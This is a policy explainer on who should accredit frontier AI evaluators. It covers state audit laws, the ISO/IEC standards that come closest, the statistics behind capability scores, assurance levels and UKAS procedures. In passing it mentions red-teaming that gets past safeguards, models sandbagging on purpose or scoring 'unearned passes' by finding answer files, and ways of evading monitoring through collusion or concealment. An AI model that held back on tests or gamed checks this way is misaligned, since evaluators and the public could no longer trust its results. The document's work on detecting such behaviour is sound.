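# Who Should Accredit Frontier AI Evaluators

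## What accrediting an evaluator means and where it stands today

Frontier AI evaluators are outside organisations that test, audit or review the most capable general-purpose AI models, or the companies that build them (frontier developers). Accreditation is a formal finding by a body called an accreditor that an organisation is competent and impartial enough to do a stated kind of work. Laboratories that test food, water and building materials have held accreditation for decades. Hardly any frontier AI evaluators do, although developers, state legislatures and the White House have begun to rely on evaluators' work.

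### From developer to accreditor

Crash testing shows how accreditation works. A carmaker sends a new model to a laboratory, whose staff crash it into a barrier and measure the forces with sensors in the dummies. The carmaker wants a good score, and buyers cannot tell a careful test from a careless one, so another organisation inspects the laboratory. Its assessors check when the sensors were last calibrated, watch the staff run a test, read the files on past jobs, and find out who owns and pays the laboratory. If satisfied, they accredit the laboratory for specific work, such as frontal impact tests. The approved work is called the scope of accreditation, and a laboratory accredited only for frontal impacts cannot claim accredited results for child seats.

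The accreditor in this example assesses the laboratory as a whole, so an accredited laboratory can still botch a particular test. The accreditor does not crash-test cars itself or judge whether any car is safe.

In AI, the developer corresponds to the carmaker and the evaluator to the laboratory, but the evaluator's instruments are much less reliable. An assessor can check a crash sensor against a known reference, but many AI tests have no agreed reference. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. Whoever accredits AI evaluators will therefore have to judge methods that other evaluators still dispute.

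People often use "accreditation" interchangeably with "certification", "designation", "registration" and "licence", but the terms have different meanings. Certification is a statement that a product, a person or a management system meets a standard, so a firm that issues certificates for cars can itself be accredited. Designation is a government's decision that an evaluator may do work with a particular legal effect, as when a ministry names the laboratories whose reports count towards approving a car for sale. Registration is entry on a list, which may require only a form and a fee. A licence is permission to do work that would be unlawful without it, and the office that grants it normally examines the applicant first.

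American state law already mixes these categories. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from an advocacy group that advised legislators on the bills, describes two new California statutes as creating a "state licensing process". By the definitions above, SB 813 provides for designation and AB 1405 for registration, though AB 1405 also bars unregistered auditors from the market, which gives registration much of the force of a licence. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing as defined above. Whatever a scheme is called, a reader can judge it by what somebody checked before the evaluator gained its status and what that status newly allows the evaluator to do.

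### The candidates, and how to compare them

Three kinds of organization could accredit frontier AI evaluators. The first is national accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom and ANAB in the United States. They already assess laboratories and certifiers in many industries against international standards, but frontier AI is new to them.

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Their staff know how to evaluate models because that has been their job so far, but vetting other evaluators is a different job.

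A purpose-built body would be a new organisation or public office created specifically to qualify and oversee AI evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The new body would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. Several of the paper's many authors work at evaluators that such a body would supervise, so they know the field but also have a stake in its rules.

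Five tests help in choosing among the candidates:

- Technical expertise: can the accreditor's own people tell a sound evaluation from a poor one? Without this, approval amounts to a check on paperwork.
- Independence: could a developer, an evaluator or a politician lean on the accreditor, through money or otherwise, to reach a convenient finding?
- Legitimacy: does the accreditor have legal authority for its decisions, and does it answer to the public for them? An evaluator that loses its accreditation will contest the decision, and a body with neither may have to back down.
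- International recognition: will other countries accept the results of evaluators it has accredited? Developers sell the same model in many countries and would rather not pay for the same audit in each.
- Ability to keep pace: can it revise its criteria as models and test methods change? Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

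Meeting one test can make it harder to meet another. International recognition usually depends on standards agreed by many countries, which take a long time to negotiate. A government institute may have the best engineers available but also be exposed to pressure from a minister. How much weight to give each test depends on how the accreditor's finding will be used. A developer choosing a contractor needs less assurance from it than a court deciding whether a company has broken the law.

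### Who evaluates frontier models now

The field is small, consisting of a few non-profits, such as METR and Transluce, the government institutes, and some commercial security firms that probe models for hacking ability or try to break their safeguards. Brundage and colleagues count adding audit providers quickly without lowering quality among the most urgent challenges for frontier AI auditing. Government capacity is also limited, at least in the US. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, has no permanent leader, and has stopped publishing its research.

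A workforce this small limits what any accreditor can do. It would have to train its own assessors or recruit them from the people whose work it plans to assess, and preparing for inspections would take evaluators' time away from testing models. Conflicts of interest are also likely, because most people able to judge an evaluator will have worked for it, competed with it or applied for a job there.

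Today's evaluators also don't work under uniform conditions that an accreditor could simply write down and enforce. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. When a developer does give an evaluator greater access, it typically does so under a one-off contract whose terms are rarely public, and it can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four assurance levels, according to how far the auditor can work without relying on the company's claims, and place the best current practice at the lowest level. They call for "rigorous third-party verification" of developers' safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information. To achieve this, they recommend an accreditation programme with tiers and specialist endorsements, so that a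 good record in cybersecurity would not give an evaluator standing in another field, such as biological risk.

### Audits fall due before anyone qualifies the auditors

Demand for audits is now growing on fixed dates, the nearest of which comes from a political pledge. In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (the parent of the developer xAI) signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls. The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them and notes that the pledges remain voluntary and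 set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

| Date | What falls due | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Each of the six companies hires an external auditor, forms an internal team to monitor model safety and announces a timetable for technical controls | Voluntary pledge |
| 1 January 2027 | Illinois's AI safety law and California's SB 813 take effect, neither yet requiring an audit | Law |
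| 31 January 2027 | The six companies have minimum internal standards in place and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance | Voluntary pledge |
| 1 January 2028 | Annual independent audits begin in Illinois; California's criteria for expert AI auditors are due | Law, though California's scheme is voluntary for developers |
| 1 January 2029 | California's registry of AI auditors is due | Law |

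California's SB 813 concerns "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), AI auditors that the state has designated as expert in assessing AI risks. The framework is voluntary, according to a California State Senate press release. Under AB 1405, as summarized by CalMatters, the state's Government Operations Agency must set up the registry by 1 January 2029.

The steps in the table come in the wrong order. An auditor that signs a contract in December 2026 could finish its first report before California has published any criteria for judging auditors, and could have been in business for two years when the registry opens. Illinois's audits start on the day California's criteria are due, but those criteria have no force in Illinois. On every date in the table up to 2028, the customer decides whether the auditor is good enough.

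Starting audits before accreditation has some advantages. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* treats the wait until 2028 as preparation time, giving the field roughly a year and a half from the bill's passage to build the expertise the law will need. Early audits would also give a future accreditor real reports to study, and criteria written without any would probably be poor. But the first contracts will set fees, access terms and report formats that will be hard to change later, and an accreditor that arrives in 2029 with stricter criteria will face firms that already have clients and a track record to defend. To influence those practices, an accreditor would need at least provisional criteria in 2027, before it has its full powers.

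### What Illinois asks of an auditor

Illinois is the only jurisdiction in this calendar that requires developers to undergo audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. California and New York had already placed safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and Illinois went further by adding an annual audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

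The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315 before it passed, applies the audit duty to "large frontier developers". These are companies that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and that, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first meets that description, whichever is later, such a company must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's main section. That section covers the company's published safety framework, its transparency reports and the truth of its statements about catastrophic risk. The Act does not ask the auditor to test a model directly.

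On the auditor itself the Act sets these conditions:

- It must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".
- It must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety.
- Neither it nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other.
- The developer may pay it, but may not make the payment or its size depend on the results.

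The audit report must describe the method and the information reviewed, list the staff involved, disclose their conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

This is a reasonable list of what to look for in an auditor, but the Act does not appoint anyone to check auditors against it. No office approves auditors, keeps a list of them or can remove one. The Act also does not define the terms that matter most here. "Generally accepted auditing standards" has a settled meaning for financial accounts but none yet for frontier AI safety. The Act requires "demonstrated competence" without specifying to whom the auditor must demonstrate it. A large accounting firm that had once hired two safety researchers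 on contract could argue that it qualifies, and so could a ten-person non-profit that had never audited a company's internal controls.

Illinois can seek civil penalties from a developer of up to $1 million for a first violation of the Act and up to $3 million for later ones. Failing to have the required audit performed is a violation, and only the Attorney General can pursue the penalties. Presumably the Attorney General could sue a developer by arguing that its auditor lacked competence or independence and so had not performed the audit the Act requires. A judge would then assess the auditor after the public had read the report, whereas an accreditor would normally do so beforehand. No such case can arise before 2028.

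The Act would be an obstacle even to an accreditor that stepped in voluntarily. Assessors usually want to read an organisation's files on past jobs, but the Act lets developers restrict auditors from taking notes or from copying, keeping or removing material. Much of the evidence of how well an auditor worked may therefore never leave the developer's premises. An accreditor would need the audit contract to give it access, and nothing in the Act obliges a developer to agree.

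Two provisions give the state a way to fill the gap. The emergency management agency must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that meet the Act's conditions, and developers may then comply with Illinois law by following the designated text. One condition is that the text require third-party audits at least substantially equivalent to the Act's. A federal scheme for qualifying auditors could therefore take effect in Illinois through designation. The White House pledge is unlikely to qualify, because a designated text must require the audits. The agency must also send the legislature an annual report with any changes it recommends to the Act. The first report is due by 1 January 2029, a year after the first audits begin.

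## Deciding which evaluation work to accredit

An accreditor has to specify the work before it can judge who does it well, and "frontier evaluator" covers at least four jobs. Capability testing measures whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network. Safeguard testing, often called red-teaming, checks whether testers can get past the refusals and filters meant to stop people from misusing that ability. Compliance auditing checks whether a developer kept to its safety framework, the document in which it commits to tests and precautions. The Illinois audits are mostly compliance audits. In a risk review, outsiders judge whether the evidence supports the developer's argument that its models are safe enough.

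### Four jobs under one name

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes how the Forum's member companies use outsiders. It covers every job except compliance auditing, which Brundage and colleagues describe.

| Job | Evidence | Access needed | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability testing | Scores on tasks that stand in for a dangerous activity | A version of the model with little safety training, and time to work with it | Getting the best out of a model, statistics, expertise in the danger itself |
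| Safeguard testing | Attacks that worked, and the effort they took | The model with its release safeguards on, known weaknesses, the developer's content rules | Red-teaming, plus enough chemistry or hacking to disguise a request |
| Compliance auditing | Release checklists, escalation logs, decision records, interviews | Internal documents and staff | Auditing, interviewing, enough AI knowledge to notice a missing record |
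| Risk review | The developer's risk report and the tests behind it | The full report, its assumptions and test methods, and its authors | Analysing safety arguments, expertise in each risk |

Capability testers want the developer to remove a model's refusals, which can look like inability from outside, while safeguard testers need the refusals in place so they can attack them. The Forum, which speaks for the companies that would have to hand the model over, suggests that a representative version may be enough for capability work and that a version with limited safety training might help. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) makes such a version part of its minimum access. The paper's argument is stronger, because safeguards can hide what a model is able to do.

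Buck, who works at the AI safety group Redwood Research, sorts assessments differently, into those that generate facts and those that analyse evidence. He puts METR's and AISI's capability tests in the first group and METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk in the second. He doubts that one organisation should do both, because the skills seem so different. He also finds it odd that papers such as *Frontier AI Auditing* group them together.

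Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the part examined and wrong about the company. For example, a developer's flagship product may be well controlled while an internal tool with wider permissions goes unexamined, or its public service may be secure while thieves can reach the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Somebody therefore has to put the findings together. An accreditor can allow for both concerns by accrediting each job separately and letting a lead auditor hire accredited specialists. Brundage and colleagues expect lead auditors to use subcontractors.

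### The nearest existing standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, publish separate standards for organisations that test, inspect, certify or verify. None of these standards fits frontier AI exactly.

Capability testing is closest to ordinary laboratory work, which ISO/IEC 17025 covers. According to ISO (2017), that standard applies to any organisation doing laboratory activities, whatever its number of staff, so a ten-person non-profit could seek accreditation.

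Safeguard testing only partly fits laboratory accreditation. A team can run a fixed set of known attacks much as a laboratory runs any other test, but the outcome of open-ended attacks depends heavily on the testers' skill and creativity, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges. "We found no way through in 200 hours" describes the testers' effort rather than measuring a property of the model. UKAS's *The Expression of Uncertainty in Testing* says that the strict concept of measurement uncertainty does not readily apply to qualitative tests. ILAC (2021), guidance from what was then the global association of laboratory accreditors, suggests using the probability of false positives or false negatives for such tests. For a red team, the important error rate is how often it passes a safeguard that somebody else could break. Estimating that rate would require giving the team models with known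 weaknesses, as a proficiency test would do.

For compliance auditing, the closest match is ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 and ISO/IEC 17024:2026 Now Available* (2026) describes inspection bodies as organisations that examine products, processes, services or installations against defined requirements. NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026*, from Australia's accreditor, also includes work procedures among the things inspectors may examine. The private assessors who check American defence contractors' cybersecurity must meet the standard, and their work is a close parallel to compliance auditing because they go into a company and compare what it does with a written list. A new edition came out on 27 March 2026, and UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition* gives inspection bodies three years to adopt it, so a new AI scheme should start from that edition.

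The phrase "defined requirements" is a problem because a developer writes its own safety framework, can word it loosely and can revise it. An inspector can confirm that the right executive signed off a release, but can't use this standard to judge whether the developer committed to enough in its framework.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 is the other candidate for compliance work. It covers bodies that certify management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews by which a company runs some part of its business. One advantage is that an AI version already exists. ISO/IEC 42001 sets out a management system for AI, and the draft of ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for the bodies that certify companies to it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites the final text, which appeared in 2025. The certificate gives an auditor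 useful background, but it is a poor substitute for the audit because a company can run an orderly system for managing AI risk and still release a dangerous model.

The closest existing standard for risk review is ISO/IEC 17029, which covers bodies that check claims. It distinguishes verification, which confirms a claim about what has already happened, from validation, which examines whether a claim about a future use is plausible. In greenhouse gas reporting, for example, a company states its emissions and a verifier checks the statement. A risk report also makes a claim and supports it with evidence, but AI risk has no equivalent of the detailed accounting rules for emissions. ISO/IEC 17029 leaves such rules to a separate programme for each sector, and somebody would have to write the one for AI. Until then, each reviewer decides how much evidence is enough to show that a model cannot help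 to make a biological weapon. The Forum admits that results vary with the reviewer's expertise, and it put off mapping its own categories onto the existing standards.

### What ISO/IEC 17025 would demand of a model-testing laboratory

PJLA's *ISO/IEC 17025:2017 Working Document* (2017), an American accreditation body's checklist for its assessors, turns the standard into questions about a laboratory. Most of these questions make sense for a laboratory that tests models for cyber or biological capability, though some have no good answer yet.

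A laboratory must keep looking for risks to its impartiality that arise from its ownership, finances, contracts and staff, and show how it removes or reduces each one. An AI evaluator would have to record which developers pay it or lend it computing power, and which of its testers have applied for jobs at a company whose model they are testing. Evaluators who see themselves as working for the public may be surprised that a laboratory must also keep what it learns confidential unless the customer agrees to disclosure or the law requires it. An evaluator that wants the right to publish a bad result has to write that right into the contract before starting.

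To ensure that its staff are competent, the laboratory must write down what each role requires, authorise named people for particular tasks and keep checking their work. In a cyber laboratory, the person who approves a hacking task should have broken into real systems with permission. In a biology laboratory, someone with bench experience must judge whether a model's instructions would work, because a well-written protocol can fail at a step that only a practitioner would notice. These specialists may not be competent to analyse the results.

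Method validation will be the most expensive requirement. A laboratory that invents a method must show that the method suits its purpose, and frontier evaluators invent many of theirs. PJLA's checklist gives several ways to do this, including varying the test conditions, comparing the method with others and checking results between laboratories. For a cyber test, that could mean changing the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts to see how much the score changes, then giving the same tasks to human professionals of known skill. A biological test needs evidence that success on written questions correlates with success in practical lab work. A laboratory that changes a validated method must work out the effect and validate the method again if the change matters. Evaluators who rewrite their tasks every few months would be doing this continually.

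The field is furthest from the standard on traceability, the requirement that a laboratory's results connect to an accepted reference through an unbroken chain of calibrations. BIPM (2026), the international bureau of weights and measures, calls this the backbone of confidence in measurement. For a kilogram or a volt, the chain ends in the international system of units, but hacking ability has no unit. Where those units cannot apply, under the standard a laboratory may use a clearly described method that others accept as fit for the purpose, backed by suitable comparisons. A private set of tasks that several evaluators had run on the same models, with agreed scoring, might qualify one day.

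The standard also requires laboratories to record the equipment that affects a result, including its software version. An evaluator that uses one AI model to grade another should treat the grader as equipment and record its version, because a new grader can change the scores even when the tested model stays the same.

The laboratory must identify every significant source of measurement uncertainty. For a model test, these include the choice of tasks, the randomness of the model's answers and mistakes in grading. If the laboratory cannot calculate the uncertainty rigorously, it can estimate it from theory or experience.

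The report must identify what the laboratory tested, by which method and when, and state that the results relate only to the items tested. A report on an AI evaluation would name the checkpoint (a saved version of the model), the instructions it ran under and the filters that were on. The report must also mark any information the customer supplied and add a disclaimer if that information could affect the results. The disclaimer should cover a developer's assurance that the tested checkpoint is the one it will release, unless the evaluator has checked this.

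### Eighteen tasks out of fifty

Suppose a laboratory gives a model 50 hacking tasks and the model solves 18, or 36%. The developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that reaches 40%. This result alone may not be enough to conclude that the model falls short of the threshold.

The 50 tasks are a sample of all the similar tasks the laboratory could have written, and another 50 would have produced a somewhat different score. A 95% confidence interval expresses this. It comes from a method that, over many repetitions, captures the true rate about 95% of the time. The Wilson interval is a good choice for pass/fail data. With p for the observed share, n for the number of tasks and z = 1.96, its limits are:

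(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 18 out of 50 this comes to (0.398 ± 0.138) ÷ 1.077, or about 24% to 50%. The threshold is well inside that range, so the laboratory cannot tell from this result whether the model is above or below it. With 50 tasks, the model would have to solve 13 or fewer for the whole interval to lie below 40%, and 27 or more for it to lie above. If the score stayed at 36%, the laboratory would need about 580 tasks to separate it from 40%. Some coding benchmarks are that large, but others are not. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) draws on both SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89. Running the same 50 tasks again would average out the model's randomness but would not enlarge the sample of tasks.

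The usual textbook formula gives almost the same answer here, 23% to 49%, but it is unreliable when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. If the model solves none of the 50 tasks, the textbook interval has no width, as if the laboratory had proved the true rate to be zero, while the Wilson interval runs up to about 7%. *Maintaining Benchmarks* uses Wilson intervals for this reason. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found in simulations that the usual intervals fail on small evaluations, and recommends Wilson or Bayesian ones. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), Wilson was again among the two best methods on simulated pass/fail data.

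Somebody still has to decide whether a score of 18 passes. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a decision rule for how uncertainty counts in a verdict, and ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) sets out the options. Under "simple acceptance", the model passes because 36% is below the 40% threshold. A stricter rule adds a safety margin called a guard band. If the guard band were as wide as the uncertainty here, only a score of 13 or lower would pass, so 18 would fail. ILAC also describes a four-way rule, under which 18 would be a "conditional pass".

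One score can thus lead to three verdicts, depending on the decision rule, so ILAC expects the parties to agree on the rule before the laboratory measures anything. ILAC also assumes that whoever receives the verdict chooses the rule and bears the risk of a wrong verdict. That assumption does not hold in AI, where the developer may choose the rule and the public would suffer from a false pass. The accreditor or the law should therefore set the rule, and treat a doubtful result as a possible danger.

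More tasks would narrow the interval, but they would not show that the tasks measure the danger. The Forum gives the example of "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. These may test real offensive ability or only skill at puzzles. Questions about pathogens may likewise measure only general knowledge of microbiology. Analyzing the scores cannot settle this, so the evidence has to come from the validation work with human experts and realistic settings. Some of the 18 solutions may also be what *Maintaining Benchmarks* calls "unearned passes". If four were unearned, perhaps because the model found an answer file left on the test machine, the real score would be 28%.

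Poor elicitation pushes the error the other way. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform at its best, through better prompts, tools or extra training. The interval describes the model as this laboratory set it up, and a determined attacker might get far more out of it. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new methods, build suitable tools or rerun failed tests. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. A model may also hold back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The interval does not widen to account for either problem. ILAC's guidance on uncertainty offers a partial remedy, which is for a laboratory to disclose in its report any source of error it cannot evaluate. A capability report could state how many days were spent on elicitation, which methods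 were used, and that the interval does not account for any shortfall.

### Assurance levels and access levels

Two papers from January 2026 use the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box to describe these limits. With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, and white-box access adds a full one.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how long an audit takes, how much it costs and what the auditor can still miss.

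| Level | Duration and rough cost | What the auditor works from | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Black-box access and the company's own statements | Capabilities that are hard to elicit, gaps between documents and practice, any concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, internal records, interviews, repeats of some company tests | Problems in systems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
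| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Compromised monitoring, collusion, tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware checks, tamper-evident logs, several independent teams, surprise inspections | Evasion methods that the designers never imagined |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are rough guesses. They recommend AAL-1 as a floor for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 possibly during 2027 if heavy investment began soon. They describe AAL-2 and above as requiring accredited evaluators.

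Charnock and colleagues' access levels (AL1 to AL3) describe what a developer lets an evaluator do when testing for dangerous capabilities.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safety training, the model's written reasoning, and filters the evaluator can switch off | System prompt, topics covered in training, how the safeguards work and perform | At least 20 business days |
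| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning (further training on the evaluator's data), control over how the model picks words, and the probabilities behind its choices | Adds run-time settings and a detailed account of the company's own test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Adds full access to internal activity and custom training methods | Adds complete internal test reports, details of the training data, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

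Charnock and colleagues match these levels to three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, though they acknowledge that others may read the code differently. They think developers could achieve AL2 now.

The two scales do not match. AAL-1 includes logits, the raw scores a model gives to each possible next word, which Charnock and colleagues class as grey-box access. The example conclusion for AAL-1 is based on a three-week test, which is too short for AL1. A scope of accreditation should therefore state the access required as well as the level.

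An accreditor also cannot accredit an evaluator "at AL3", because developers grant access one contract at a time. It can assess whether the evaluator knows how to use that access. A team that has never fine-tuned a model, for example, would gain little from permission to do so. The scope of accreditation can also set a minimum level of access, below which the evaluator may still publish its findings but not as accredited results. Similarly, ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories working on premises they do not control to make sure that conditions there meet the standard. A developer that refused the minimum access could then not receive an accredited report. How much that mattered to the developer would depend on its customers and the law.

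### A bad scope and a better one

Accreditors in other fields define scopes in fine detail. NVLAP, an American government programme, issued North Carolina's metrology laboratory a ten-page *Scope of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2024). It gives the range and uncertainty for each kind of item the laboratory may calibrate, including lottery balls.

A careless accreditor might write this for an AI evaluator:

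> Safety evaluation and auditing of advanced AI models for catastrophic risks, in accordance with ISO/IEC 17025 and international best practice.

An evaluator staffed entirely by hackers could sign a biological finding under that sentence. It could present a compliance audit as accredited under a standard for laboratories, or replace its whole test method without telling anyone. An assessor would have nothing definite to check. A better entry, for an imaginary laboratory, might read:

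| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Activity and standard | Capability testing under ISO/IEC 17025 |
| What the laboratory measures | Share of tasks solved in finding and exploiting software flaws |
| What it tests | One identified checkpoint, with named tools and settings |
| Method | In-house method, version 2.1: 600 private tasks, validated against human professionals, with a check for unearned passes |
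| Uncertainty | 95% Wilson interval, at most 4 percentage points either side; excludes any shortfall in elicitation |
| Decision rule | "Below threshold" only if the whole interval is below it; otherwise "not shown to be below" |
| Minimum access | All AL1 access, plus fine-tuning; at least 20 business days |
| Permitted conclusion | AAL-1, about the tested system only |
| Not covered | Biological capability, safeguards, compliance with a safety framework, the developer's overall risk |
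| Fresh validation | After any significant change to the tasks, tools or grading model, or once a model solves 90% of the tasks |

With 600 independent tasks, a score of 36% has an upper limit of 39.9%, just under the threshold in the earlier example. If the tasks were variations on only 50 ideas, the laboratory's margin of error would be much wider than the formula gives, so an assessor would need to count the tasks and also read them to check for overlap.

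Defining each accreditation entry precisely has drawbacks. An evaluator that also tests biological capability would need a second entry, with different staff and another validation study. Lawmakers could also mistake one narrow entry for a complete safety check. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools and appears to have been too narrow to change much of what employers did. A law that relies on accredited evaluators should list every type of evaluation it requires, and may need to require the developer to use several evaluators.

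## Using a national accreditation body such as UKAS or ANAB

Somebody would have to check the scope entry of the imaginary laboratory with 600 hacking tasks. National accreditation bodies are the obvious place to start because they already have the procedures. But their assessors might not understand an AI evaluation well enough to notice a bad one, and UKAS's record in construction gives some reason to worry.

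### One accreditor in Britain, several in the United States

UKAS is a private non-profit company founded in 1995. It works under a memorandum of understanding with the government and has been the UK's only national accreditation body since 2009. Its chief executive, Matt Gantley, told MPs that 26 guarantors oversee it, including the Ministry of Defence and the Department for Business and Trade, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). Most of its income comes from fees charged to the organisations it accredits. UKAS's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) gives a turnover of £48 million and 36,787 assessment days across more than 2,500 accredited bodies. A dozen AI evaluators would add little to that workload, so UKAS has enough general capacity to take them on.

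UKAS is the UK's only national accreditor, but it cannot stop organisations from testing or certifying without accreditation. They can usually do so unless a law, a regulator or a customer requires accreditation.

American accreditors compete for customers. ANAB, which belongs to the American National Standards Institute, accredits organisations to the four standards that come closest to fitting AI evaluators (ISO/IEC 17020, 17021-1, 17025 and 17029). PJLA also accredits laboratories, as does NVLAP, a government programme. Public authorities decide which accreditors to accept. Florida's environmental laboratory programme, for example, recognises only two for ISO/IEC 17025 work, including ANAB. Illinois has not specified which accreditors it accepts for AI auditors, but an auditor there could still seek ANAB accreditation as evidence of the competence that state law requires.

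The drawback of competition between accreditors is that an evaluator expecting strict scrutiny from one can apply to another. British evaluators can't do this because UKAS is the UK's only national accreditor, but their customers also have no alternative if UKAS does poor work.

Accreditors must themselves meet ISO/IEC 17011. This standard bars an accreditor from selling consultancy or doing the kind of testing it accredits, which would matter to any accreditor that also evaluates models. The accreditor must have access to people competent in each field it covers. Someone who took no part in the assessment must make the final decision, and the accreditor must hear appeals. It must reassess each accredited body at least every five years, with no more than two years between assessments. PJLA's *Accreditation Procedure* (2025) cites recognition under this standard, and teams from other countries'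 accreditors review UKAS every four years. Passing these reviews helps an accreditor's findings gain acceptance abroad.

### An application from start to finish

UKAS's *Standard Terms of Business* (2026) and the worked example for a small laboratory in UKAS's *Accreditation costs* show what the imaginary laboratory would go through:

1. The laboratory sends in a form and pays £1,796, which it does not get back if it withdraws. It then sets out the scope it wants, and UKAS holds a call to discuss it.
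2. An assessment manager scores the laboratory's readiness. If the score is low, UKAS encourages it to pay for a pre-assessment, which looks for gaps before the full assessment.
3. Assessors read the quality manual and the technical documents. For this laboratory, those would include the validation study, the grading instructions and the record of changes to the tasks.
4. A lead assessor and two technical assessors visit for a day and a half. The lead assessor is responsible for the assessment as a whole, while the technical assessors judge whether the tests are sound and the staff can do them.
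5. The assessors list any nonconformities, meaning failures to meet the standard. The laboratory must send evidence by an agreed date that it has fixed them, and it pays for the time UKAS spends reading that evidence.
6. UKAS grants or refuses accreditation. The laboratory has a month to appeal.
7. UKAS returns after six months and then about once a year to examine a sample of the work. In the fourth year it reassesses everything in the scope.

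If the laboratory later stops meeting the requirements, UKAS can suspend or withdraw all or part of its accreditation. An evaluator could therefore lose its accreditation for cyber testing but keep it for biology. To add a type of testing, it would have to apply for an extension to scope, which UKAS charges for by the day.

Assessors also watch the applicant do a real job, which is called "witnessing". A compliance auditor works at the developer's offices, so the developer would have to let UKAS in too. Most frontier developers are in the United States, and witnessing abroad costs more. In one of its examples, UKAS charges £2,282 for two assessors' travelling time, plus flights.

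A serious evaluator could easily afford any of these fees. For the small laboratory, the application, first assessment, three surveillance visits and reassessment come to about £41,350 before tax. UKAS puts the reassessment of a larger laboratory at £15,740, compared with about £9,500 for the small one. For a small inspection body, the nearest match to a compliance auditor, UKAS estimates £9,011, including one witnessed inspection. By comparison, Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that prices for a single audit at the lowest assurance level start at $300,000.

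The small laboratory in UKAS's example tests soil, though, using between five and eight familiar techniques. UKAS allows a total of seven and a quarter days of assessors' time for the first assessment. At an AI laboratory, the same team would have to judge hundreds of private tasks, a comparison with human hackers, a grading model and the staff's skill at elicitation. That would probably take closer to five times as many days, which at UKAS's rate of £1,195 a day would still cost only about £43,000 before expenses.

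Finding the technical assessors would be harder than paying for the extra days. When a specialist charges more than £650 a day, UKAS reserves the right to charge the customer the excess. If AI security experts charged £2,000 a day, having two on site for a day and a half each would add £4,050 to the bill. An evaluator could afford that, but UKAS would still have to find two experts with no ties to the evaluator.

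### The first AI programme accredits management-system certifiers

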